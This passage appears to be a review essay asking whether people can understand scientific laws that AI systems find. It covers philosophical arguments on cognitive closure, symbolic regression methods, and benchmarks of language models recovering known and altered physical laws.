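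Smith's two comparisons support different conclusions. A language model is hard to grasp partly because it is so long. Someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would read about 1.4 billion words in a forty-year career. At one weight per word, reading a model with 100 billion weights would take about seventy careers. The central equation of quantum mechanics fits on one line, so length isn't what stops a dog from understanding it, and more time wouldn't help.

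David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, denies that people could ever be in the dog's position. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues from the theory of computation that the human brain is a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run if it has enough time and memory. In his view, the brain's only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory, and people can extend both with technology. He says that any special hardware an alien or an AI had for concepts that we lack could only be another kind of computer, and that an artificial device could perform the same computations for us. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he adds that people have extended their understanding for centuries with pencil and paper.

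Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. He also asked whether American adults who scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey could learn quantum computing. Between 21% and 24% scored at that level, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said they could, apart from those with brain damage, but that they might first have to learn much of the culture around the subject, including its logic and mathematics. He also mentioned a man who says he would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn. By the same reasoning, people might never learn a machine's principle even if everyone could understand it in Deutsch's sense.

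The commenters on LessWrong object that carrying out a computation differs from understanding it. A person who follows a long set of instructions with a notebook may reach the right answer, but any understanding would belong to the person and the notebook together. One commenter accepts that a gradually enhanced brain might come to understand anything. But the hopeful argument is about ordinary people, and the enhanced person could still be unable to explain the idea to them.

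Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reject McGinn's argument on other grounds. They distinguish having a true theory from having an intuitive grasp of it. People can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, although it wrongly puts the Earth at the centre of the solar system, and they might write down a true theory without ever grasping it intuitively. McGinn's evidence is that consciousness bewilders people, but Vlerick and Boudry argue that this shows at most a lack of intuitive grasp, so the true theory could still be within reach.

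Their distinction defends human science against McGinn, but it does little to reassure us about machine-made principles. Krenn fears a true theory that nobody can grasp, and the detector designs that his team could verify but not understand are already close to that.

To establish closure, McGinn or Smith would need to identify a true theory and explain, from how human minds form concepts, why no amount of teaching could convey it. Vlerick and Boudry require that the obstacle lie in the mind rather than the world, which excludes regions of the universe too distant for any being to observe. They also require that the obstacle hold in principle and that the theory be completely inaccessible. A failed attempt to teach a theory, however long, would not meet all of these conditions.

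Deutsch would need to show that a brain able to run any program can also understand any explanation. Even if he did, his conclusion would be about people with unlimited time and memory, whereas the hopeful argument depends on people being able to learn the principle within a working life. A theory that took 300 years to study would be consistent with his conclusion, but nobody would live long enough to learn it.

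### Methods that nobody can follow

Sometimes people understand a result but cannot follow the process that produced it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque. In Duede's summary, a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether an opaque process justifies a claim. Large neural networks are opaque in this sense even though anyone with the file can read every weight, because reading the weights does not reveal what rule the network follows. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whom Duede also discusses, argues that scientists need access to that rule to explain the network's outputs and detect artefacts, which are results produced by a quirk of the data or the tool.

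Sullivan thinks understanding is limited mainly by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to describe, rather than by the model's opacity. The rule for moving Schelling's coins is easy to understand, but at first his model showed only how segregation could arise. Finding out whether it does arise that way required studying real neighbourhoods, not the checkerboard. Many years later, empirical studies provided some limited evidence that individual preferences are an actual cause.

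Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They tested its predictions of 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, on 76,214 patients, and it was 15% more accurate than earlier methods. One of its builders said they did not know how it worked. According to Sullivan, the network shows that a single model can predict many diseases from past records, but not why a particular marker goes with a particular disease. The network may have picked up a cause or only a proxy, like an image classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Sullivan argues that scientists can settle which it is with evidence about the disease, without tracing every weight.

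The wolf example also supports looking inside the model. Researchers can expose such a mistake by mapping which parts of a picture the classifier relies on, and without some such information, doctors would not know which link to test. Sullivan accepts that a model would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs. In a later paper, she says that the more abstract features on which the model bases its decisions matter, rather than its inner detail. She therefore tolerates less opacity than it may seem. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies to her by treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture a regularity without the principles behind it. Kepler's laws of planetary motion are an example, and astronomers used them for decades before Newton explained them.

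Duede distinguishes the "context of discovery", in which scientists arrive at a hypothesis, from the "context of justification", in which they establish whether it is true. He argues that an opaque network can safely help with discovery if scientists then justify the hypothesis by independent means. The proof of the knot theorem, for example, does not mention the network, so a mathematician can check every step without knowing how anyone thought of the theorem.

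His other case is a network that researchers trained to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. This gave the researchers reason to think the theory was missing something. They compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Geophysicists had not previously considered these quantities relevant. Duede thinks they can now judge the improved theory by their field's usual standards, whether or not the network represents stress.

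In both cases, people turned the network's output into a statement that others could test. Duede himself says opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat the output as the finding, and he puts protein structure prediction in that category.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) disputes the separation of discovery from justification, arguing that the two are often intertwined. Scientists decide which suggestions to pursue partly by judging how reliable their source is. Suppose a program ranks ten million molecules and a laboratory can test only a hundred. The chemists must trust the program about all the others. Independent tests will catch a bad molecule among the hundred, but they won't reveal a good one that the program ranked too low to be tested.

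Duede's argument still seems right for principles that people can read. Anyone can test the consequences of a short law, whether it came from a neural network or from a dream, as in the probably apocryphal story of how August Kekulé found the structure of benzene.

### Whether science needs people to understand it

In a 2000 short story by Ted Chiang, enhanced humans have taken over original science and ordinary scientists can only try to interpret their work. The computational biologist Matthew Carter treats this as a practical problem in his 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem*. His concern is with what AI systems produce rather than how they work inside. He fears that they will express their findings in concepts that do not match ours and in forms that suit other AI systems. Laboratories, clinics and regulators could not act on such findings, and valuable discoveries would be lost among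 output that nobody could interpret.

Carter's essay is a forecast with little direct evidence. The closest it comes to an observation is that some agents stopped using English on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. He admits that Moltbook is much closer to "AI slop" than to science.

Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, though researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Medicine therefore seems able to manage without explanations. Carter replies that people can trace how metformin became a medicine, from herbal remedies and chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials. This gives doctors reasons they can check for believing that it works. Without fully knowing the mechanism, they are less able to predict what would happen if a chemist altered the molecule. The example supports Albergotti's view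 that therapies can come before explanations, but only where someone can run a trial and observe the result.

Chess raises the same question, because the best programs make moves that even grandmasters cannot always explain. Jeannot (2026) says in *The Industrialization of Research* that people trust these moves because the programs win. Carter adds that today's top players, who study with such programs, are stronger than any earlier generation.

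But a chess game has fixed rules and produces an undisputed result within hours. A scientific idea may take much longer to confirm. The Dwarkesh Podcast gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the sun. His critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. They do, but by so little that astronomers first measured the shift in 1838. For two thousand years, anyone who accepted only theories with a record of successful predictions would have lacked this evidence for his theory.

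A stronger reason to leave people out is that they may slow the machines down. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers, but Carter writes that a human partner added nothing after the program AlphaZero taught itself the game in 2017. He connects this with *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that AI methods relying on computing power repeatedly beat methods built on human knowledge. Carter concludes that AI scientists will probably do better without human involvement. Shalyt and colleagues concede that attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress".

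Shalyt and colleagues nevertheless want AI to look for explicit theories. They argue that Sutton's lesson applies where data are plentiful, whereas new physics has often begun with sparse or misinterpreted data. They also argue that a predictor without a stated theory is harder to prove wrong. Engineers can retrain it when it fails, but they have no assumption to question, whereas the failure of a stated theory can show physicists which idea to give up. Jeannot adds that understanding helps scientists find errors, reason by analogy and know when a theory will break down.

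These benefits are greatest when tests are slow or expensive, or when people want to apply a result to untried conditions. A laboratory that can test a new catalyst in an afternoon loses little by using it before anyone can explain it. But an engineer who must predict how a material will behave over fifty years cannot wait for the result, and needs some reason to believe that the pattern in today's data will continue.

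Understanding can also come after a discovery, from someone other than the discoverer. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, recall that Jocelyn Bell Burnell was a second-year doctoral student in 1967 when she noticed regular bursts in the output of a radio telescope. She could not explain the bursts, which she called "scruff", but she kept collecting data. Her supervisor Antony Hewish and others worked out that the source was a new kind of object, a pulsar. Duede and Friedman conclude that a discoverer, human or machine, does not need a general understanding of the field, although that understanding matters to science in other ways. An AI system could therefore publish findings before people understand them, as long as people could work on them afterwards.

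Carter's proposals are meant to make that later work possible. He wants archives in which people can question AI-generated findings, because preprint servers and databases such as UniProt, which catalogues proteins, were not designed for output on this scale. He also wants systems built to explain findings, and a "translation layer" between human and machine science. He proposes that researchers study whole communities of AI scientists to see where the AIs' concepts are moving away from ours. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that measuring how much a system has compressed its predictions might reveal an important discovery before anyone could say what it was.

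Carter does not describe how a translation layer would work or how anyone would check it. Jeannot warns that people might come to depend on AI both to produce theories and to explain them, so a fluent but false explanation could easily go unnoticed. One safeguard would be to have people study the explanation and then predict the results of new experiments without the machine's help. If they did clearly better than people who had not seen the explanation, they would have learned something real from it. If they did no better, the translator might be poor, the students might need more time, or the idea might be beyond human understanding. Only repeated failure with many translators and many students would start to favour the last explanation, which is McGinn's, over the other two.

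## Experiments in which AI must find a law from data

Researchers can test whether an AI program can find scientific laws by giving it measurements that follow a known law and checking whether it returns that law. Many of these experiments use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data well.

### How symbolic regression works

A symbolic regression program usually stores each formula as a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and each fork is an operation on the branches below it. For the falling ball, the leaves could be t, g and ½, and the operations could be +, −, × and ÷. The law d = ½gt² is a tree that multiplies ½ × g by t × t.

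Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, describe the classic way to search such trees, called genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza pioneered. It imitates breeding:

1. The program makes a population of random trees, such as g + t, t × t and (½ × g) × t.
2. It compares each tree's predictions with the data. The ball falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 metres in two. The tree g + t gives 10.8 and 11.8, while (½ × g) × t gives 4.9 and 9.8.
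3. It keeps mostly the better trees, with some randomness so that a poor one occasionally survives.
4. It alters the survivors. Mutation replaces a branch with a random one, and crossover swaps branches between two trees. If t × t replaces the t in (½ × g) × t, the result is the correct law.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often for many generations.

When programs score the trees on error alone, the trees tend to grow and fit the noise. Many programs therefore add a penalty of λ × C to the error, where C measures the formula's complexity and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. Others keep the most accurate formula of each length and leave the user to find where extra length hardly reduces the error. Programs that use minimum description length choose the formula that needs the fewest bits to encode both itself and its errors on the data. With the first two methods, the final formula depends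 partly on someone's judgement of how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

### The size of the space

With four possible operations and three possible leaves, the number of trees containing n operations is C<sub>n</sub> × 4<sup>n</sup> × 3<sup>n+1</sup>. Here C<sub>n</sub> is the number of shapes such a tree can have, which is 5 for three operations, 42 for five and 16,796 for ten.

The falling-ball law needs three operations, and there are only 25,920 trees of that size. Sixty of them equal ½gt², so even random guessing would soon find one. A computer that tested a million trees a second would take half a minute to check the roughly 31 million trees with five operations, but about a century to check the roughly 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> trees with ten. Many trees are duplicates, since g × t and t × g are the same formula, but removing them only delays the point at which there are too many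 to check.

Genetic programming avoids checking every tree by building on partial successes. This works when a partly correct formula also partly fits the data, as ½gt does for short falls. If the correct pieces improve the fit only once they are all in place, the fit can't guide the search.

### What the hardness proof rules out

Virgolin and Pissis proved that no method can remove this difficulty in every case, on an assumption that most computer scientists accept. Their proof turns a number puzzle into a symbolic regression problem. In one example of the puzzle, the goal is to make a given total by adding 6s, 9s and 20s. A total of 44 is possible, as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 20, but 43 is not. The regression problem for 43 has a single row of data, with 6, 9 and 20 as the inputs and 43 as the output, and allows only addition. A formula can fit that row exactly only if the puzzle has a solution.

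A method that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. But the puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases of it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and logistics. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Virgolin and Pissis extend the proof to formulas with adjustable constants by adding a second row of zeros, which forces the constant to be zero.

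*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that sums are too simple to represent formulas such as sin(x² + 2x³), and gives a second proof of NP-hardness that covers more complex expressions.

These theorems concern the worst case, so a program could still quickly find the laws that physicists care about, or find a good formula without being able to prove that it is the best. The puzzle is hard only when the numbers are enormous, and its single row of data does not resemble a physical experiment. A physicist searching for the best formula faces the same problem, so the theorems do not show that people have an advantage over machines.

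### What earlier programs found, and what they were given

BACON, a program that the cognitive scientist Pat Langley described in 1981, uses a few rules of thumb instead of random breeding. If two quantities rise together, BACON calculates their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it calculates their product. If a quantity stays constant, BACON reports it as a law. The table below applies these rules to the planets. D is a planet's distance from the sun as a multiple of the Earth's, and P is its orbital period in years.

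| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D³/P², which is constant. This is Kepler's third law. BACON also recovered Boyle's law of gases and Ohm's law of electric current. But Langley supplied the rules and the columns of data, and nobody could have written down the column of distances from the sun before Copernicus.

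In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson applied genetic programming to recordings of real pendulums and oscillators, using software that became known as Eureqa. It recovered formulas for the energy of these systems, including a double pendulum, which moves chaotically. A search for constant quantities can easily return useless ones, such as t − t, so Schmidt and Lipson rewarded formulas that correctly predicted how a change in one variable accompanies a change in another. In 2012 Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer pointed out that this scoring rule implicitly contained Hamilton's equations and Newton's second law, so the method had more physics built into it than it seemed.

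SINDy, a method that Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, finds equations for how a system changes over time. The user supplies a library of possible terms, such as x, y, xy and x². SINDy fits all of them at once, deletes those with small coefficients and fits the rest again. From simulated data, it recovered the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of chaos. A library of all powers and products up to the fifth degree has 56 terms for each of the three equations, but the correct equations use only seven terms in total. The search is fast because SINDy only selects from the supplied terms, so it cannot recover a law that needs a term missing from the library.

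AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, recovered all 100 equations in a set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while Eureqa recovered 71. It trains a neural network to imitate the unknown formula and then tests the network for symmetries. For example, if shifting two positions by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, only the distance between them matters, so AI Feynman can replace the two variables with one. It also uses units, which can determine much of a formula. In the falling-ball equation, the distance is in metres and g is in metres per second squared, so g must be multiplied by t², and only the ½ remains to be found.

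AI Feynman outperformed Eureqa largely because its designers built in knowledge about physics formulas, including that many have symmetries. That knowledge would help less in cell biology, where symmetries are rare.

### When a language model already knows the answer

Language models bring far more prior knowledge to the search. They can propose formulas that suit the problem and revise them when the fit is poor. But a model given variables called force, mass and distance may recall Newton's law of gravitation without using the measurements. This memorisation problem makes a high score on textbook equations hard to interpret.

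In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs that a small language model had recalled the Feynman equations, because its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts. To prevent recall, they built 239 new problems in two groups.

Of the problems, 111 are textbook equations rearranged into less familiar forms. The law of gravitation, for instance, might be rearranged to give the distance between two bodies from their masses and the force. Any problem that a model could solve without data was discarded. The other 128 problems combine standard terms with invented ones. The rate of a chemical reaction might include the usual term −kA, where A is the concentration, and an artificial one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o proposed the invented terms and judged whether they were new, and two experts checked that the results were plausible. Another language model might still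 guess GPT-4o's terms more easily than a physicist would.

Shojaee and colleagues tested four methods with three language models, allowing 1,000 model calls per problem. GPT-4o judged whether each answer had the same form as the true law, ignoring the values of constants, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 94.6% of a sample. The highest score on the rearranged equations was 31.5%, from LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini. That combination's results on all the groups show how much a formula that fits the data well can differ from the correct one.

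| Problems | Correct form (%) | All test predictions within 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged textbook equations | 31.5 | 39.6 |
| Chemistry, with invented terms | 11.1 | 52.8 |
| Biology, with invented terms | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| Physics, with invented terms | 9.9 | 36.4 |
| Materials science, with invented terms | 20.2 | 88.3 |

In materials science, LLM-SR found an accurate formula for nearly nine problems in ten but the correct form for only two in ten. So at most 23% of its accurate formulas could have been the true law. A scientist who did not know the answer could not have told which formulas were correct from how well they fit data of the same kind.

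The models in this test were weak even by the standards of 2025, and later work on the same problems has mostly changed the methods. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that every method it compares found the correct form on fewer than 10% of problems. Its judge, GPT-5, had extra instructions not to alter constants in the true equation, so stricter marking may explain part of the drop from 31.5%. Two papers from October 2026 measure numerical accuracy instead. In *RISR* (2026), which uses an open model with 30 billion parameters, a search using only the language model came within 1% on 7.75% of problems and within 0.1% on none.

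*L2G-SR* (2026) gives results for an even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Direct prompting and LLM-SR each reached the 1% standard on 34% of the rearranged equations. On the physics problems with invented terms, LLM-SR reached it on 7% and direct prompting on none. Rearranging a textbook law may therefore do little to stop a model from relying on memory, because a model that recalls the law can do the algebra. None of these figures comes from a leading model of late 2026, and a system like GPT-6 Astra might do much better.

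A language model can also help without writing any formulas. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) tested PySR, a genetic programming tool, on the Feynman equations. On its own, PySR predicted 92.2% of test values to within 10%. The figure rose to 95.8% when a language model chose the search settings and PySR built the formulas, but fell to 89.2% when the language model wrote the formulas itself. The results varied so much between equations that these differences are only suggestive. Still, the language model did worst when it wrote the formulas, even though that is where remembering textbook equations should have helped it most.

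### Experiments in altered worlds

An AI system that is given a table of data skips much of a scientist's work, because someone has already decided what to measure. In several newer tests, the system runs its own experiments in a simulated world whose laws differ from ours. For example, if gravity there weakens with distance at a different rate, a formula recalled from a textbook will give wrong predictions.

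NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in April 2026, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics in which AI must find a law from data. The team tested 11 language models. The best could discover altered physical laws in simple systems, but their success rate fell steeply as the systems became more complex, and even small amounts of measurement noise greatly reduced it. Some of the stronger models did worse when they could run code, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

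*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that interactive tests of this kind usually keep the standard law, change its numbers and tell the system which variables matter. In its simulated worlds, an AI agent places test particles, watches their noisy paths and has to work out an unusual force law. Sometimes the agent must give up its first idea entirely. Part of the score depends on how well the agent's law predicts the paths of new particles.

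*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a control scene, a room with three balls, a decorative grey tile and ordinary physics. Each of the next fourteen scenes changes a single law. A system that had learned to expect an altered law in every scene would wrongly report one in the control scene too.

### Searching for concepts and principles

A formula can use only the quantities available to the program. AI-Newton, which physicists at Peking University described in 2025, tries to create new ones. It works from noisy data on objects' positions over time in 46 simulated mechanics experiments, and starts with no concept of mass, energy or force. When a constant in its formulas depends only on which object took part, AI-Newton can define that constant as a property of the object, such as mass. Later formulas can use the new concept, which keeps them short.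 AI-Newton recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

This is closer than formula fitting to what step 3 of the hopeful argument requires, because a few of the resulting laws cover many experiments. But the physicists chose experiments that Newtonian mechanics explains, and they knew which concepts would be useful. In an unfamiliar field, a program could define thousands of quantities that don't help it find a law.

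*Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2026) describes PiEvo, a system that works with principles written as sentences rather than formulas, such as a claim about which feature of a molecule makes it active. PiEvo gives each principle a probability and uses the most likely one to suggest candidates for testing. For each candidate, it estimates how far the result will fall short of the best available option's, squares that shortfall, and divides it by the information the test should give about which principle is right. It then tests the candidate with the lowest score. A candidate expected to fall 3 points short and yield 3 bits scores 9/3 = 3, so PiEvo tests it before one expected to fall 2 points short and yield 1 bit, which scores 4.

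PiEvo also gives each result an anomaly score. A result z standard deviations from the prediction scores 1 − e<sup>−z</sup>, so a result two standard deviations away scores 0.86. When enough scores exceed a threshold, a language model proposes a new principle to account for those results, and PiEvo recalculates the probabilities using all the evidence so far.

Pu and colleagues tested PiEvo on four tasks: optical nanomaterials, biologically active molecules, superconductors and metal complexes. PiEvo had 24 trials per task, with results coming from a predictive model instead of laboratory experiments. The score was the best result as a percentage of a reference value. PiEvo averaged 91% with one language model and 93% with another, while PiFlow, an earlier system that treats its principles as fixed, averaged 70% and 71%. Much of the lead comes from the active molecules, where PiEvo scored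 about 150%. Without that task, PiEvo averages 71% against PiFlow's 61% with one language model, and 73% against 68% with the other.

These scores measure how good the best candidate was, not whether a principle is true. PiEvo rates how well a principle fits a candidate partly by comparing numerical summaries of their texts, so a principle could gain probability because its wording resembles that of successful candidates. Pu and colleagues provide better evidence in a single case study, which they chose themselves, of tiny helices that absorb left- and right-handed light differently. Within 30 rounds, PiEvo attributed the effect to interference between two patterns of charge and current in the helix, and they then found support for this in a detailed simulation of the light.

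### People and AI systems as theorists

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with people on a social science task. They asked 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 AI models to predict which academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality, and to explain why. The people and models were given 13 features of a paper, such as its field and the estimated share of women among its authors. For each topic, they picked the five features and the three pairs of features that they expected to matter most, and predicted the direction of each effect.

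Li and colleagues then compared these choices with the patterns that machine learning found in roughly 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender. A perfect set of choices scores 1, and random choices average 0. Someone who picked two of the five features correctly and otherwise chose irrelevant ones would score 0.4. The pooled scores combine the choices of everyone in a group.

| Task | Average person | Average AI model | People pooled | AI models pooled |
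|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average AI model did at least about as well as the average person on every task, and much better on one. People gained more from pooling their answers because they made more varied mistakes, although their lead over the AI models after pooling was statistically significant only for single features and race. The AI models gave very similar explanations. In a search, 25 systems that propose similar explanations would explore few more possibilities than one.

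The AI theories were also more elaborate. Their diagrams typically had seven causal paths and five hidden variables, while the human diagrams typically had five and two. Two professors and a language model rated the theories without knowing who had written them, and all three preferred the AI theories. Theories with more causal paths received higher ratings but did not predict the data any better.

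After seeing the results, the theorists could revise their explanations. On average, the AI models changed theirs 42% more than people did, but they made changes of about the same size whether their predictions had been right or wrong. People made larger changes when their predictions had failed. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have been writing a new answer using the added information instead of correcting an earlier belief.

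The study covers one subject, and its answer key consists of correlations, so a theory could match it and still be wrong about causes. The models may also have read some of the relevant literature. The human theorists spent an average of 2.7 hours on the survey and had no reward for accuracy beyond authorship of the paper. They might have done better with more time or a stronger incentive.

### From known laws to unknown ones

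When a program is tested on a known law, researchers can judge its success by comparing its answer with that law. Success shows that the method can work when a short law exists, the data include the right variables and the program has the operations to express the law. A system that cannot find an altered law of gravity in a clean simulation is unlikely to find a new law in messy data.

But every answer in these experiments is short because someone wrote it down, even when the law was invented. If a program scored 100%, we still wouldn't know how many unsolved questions have short answers. Formulas that programs find in real data, where nobody knew the answer, are better evidence of that. Researchers testing a known law can also stop when the right formula appears, whereas if the law were unknown, that formula would be one of many that fit the data.

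Scientists can narrow the choice by testing each formula on data outside the range used to find it. Shojaee and colleagues found that the methods that recovered the correct form more often also made more accurate predictions on such data. For example, a program given only data for Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars could fit all four with either Kepler's law or a cubic polynomial. Jupiter's orbital period is 11.86 years. Kepler's law predicts 11.87 years, while the polynomial predicts a little over 8.

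## Whether accurate predictors have learned the law

Symbolic regression returns a formula, but many of the most successful AI predictors are neural networks, which return only predictions. People might still extract a principle from such a network if it has learned a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules that generate the data. If the network has instead learned rules of thumb, it may predict just as well without containing any principle to extract.

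Kepler's ellipses predicted where each planet would be. Newton's later laws also gave the force on the planet, and they applied to cannonballs and tides too. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws.

### Predicting orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones.

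The network predicted well, even for solar systems outside its training data. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet would not move, and a hundred steps ahead it was roughly 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues built a test called an inductive bias probe. It has a network learn a new task from a few examples, which reveals the network's inductive bias, its preference for some patterns over others. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should base its guesses on the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and velocities).

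Their simplest case is a walker on a row of five squares who starts on the first and can move left, move right or stay. The state is the square where the walker ends up. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square. The probe has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next move in long lists of legal moves.
2. Give every square a random label, 0 or 1. Continue the training on 100 lists of moves with the correct labels, which is called fine-tuning.
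3. Record the labels the network gives to new lists.
4. Start again from step 2 with different random labels, 100 times in all.

The first measure, R-IB, rises when the network gives the same label to lists that end on the same square. The second, D-IB, rises when it gives different labels to lists that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues scale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every list the same label would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so a good result requires high scores on both.

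The transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, yet it scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running summary after every move, scored highest, with 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high when the row had two squares and fell as Vafa and colleagues added squares.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which the state is the position of the pieces. More than 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. But when they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, though the resulting board still allowed the same legal next moves as the true one. The original training rewarded only predicting moves, so distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves would have earned little extra reward. The transformer was worse at distinguishing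 such boards, with a D-IB of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for other pairs.

### The search for a force law

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

A more direct test used Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r², which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance r between them. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. They scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removed the effect of the masses. The network needed only to learn that the force points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance, but its predictions were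 poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five random samples, which they called galaxies.

| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force, apart from a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r² |
| Network, galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m<sub>2</sub>) |
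| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m<sub>1</sub>) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>m<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 do not contain the distance. They always give a value between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true force on a planet falls by a factor of almost 20,000 between the smallest and largest orbits in the simulation. Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so it is more likely that the predictions followed no short formula and that the search returned formulas that happened to fit slightly.

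The search worked when the predictions were good. Vafa and colleagues ran it on predictions from a simple method that was given the true state and estimated each force from the two most similar training examples. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

That comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit and the network saw only positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network the true force at two points on every orbit in the test. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. This time symbolic regression returned m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>, which is also wrong, so missing information about the masses doesn't seem to explain the failure.

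General language models have encountered Newton's law in their training. Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five solar systems. For each system, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of those positions. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers were forces. The masses are constant within one solar system, so the force multiplied by the square of the planet's distance from the sun is constant too. BACON's rules from 1981 would find this in two steps if someone supplied the distances. Most of the language models' predictions were poor, so in this small test, models from 2025 failed to apply a law they could have stated.

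### Why the network learned ellipses

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three choices in Vafa and colleagues' training setup.

The first was tokenisation, which means turning data into separate symbols. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a list of numbers that started out random, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from a weighted sum of its numbers in the trained network. They got an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a smaller experiment with sine waves, doubling the number of bins meant the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn their positions equally well.

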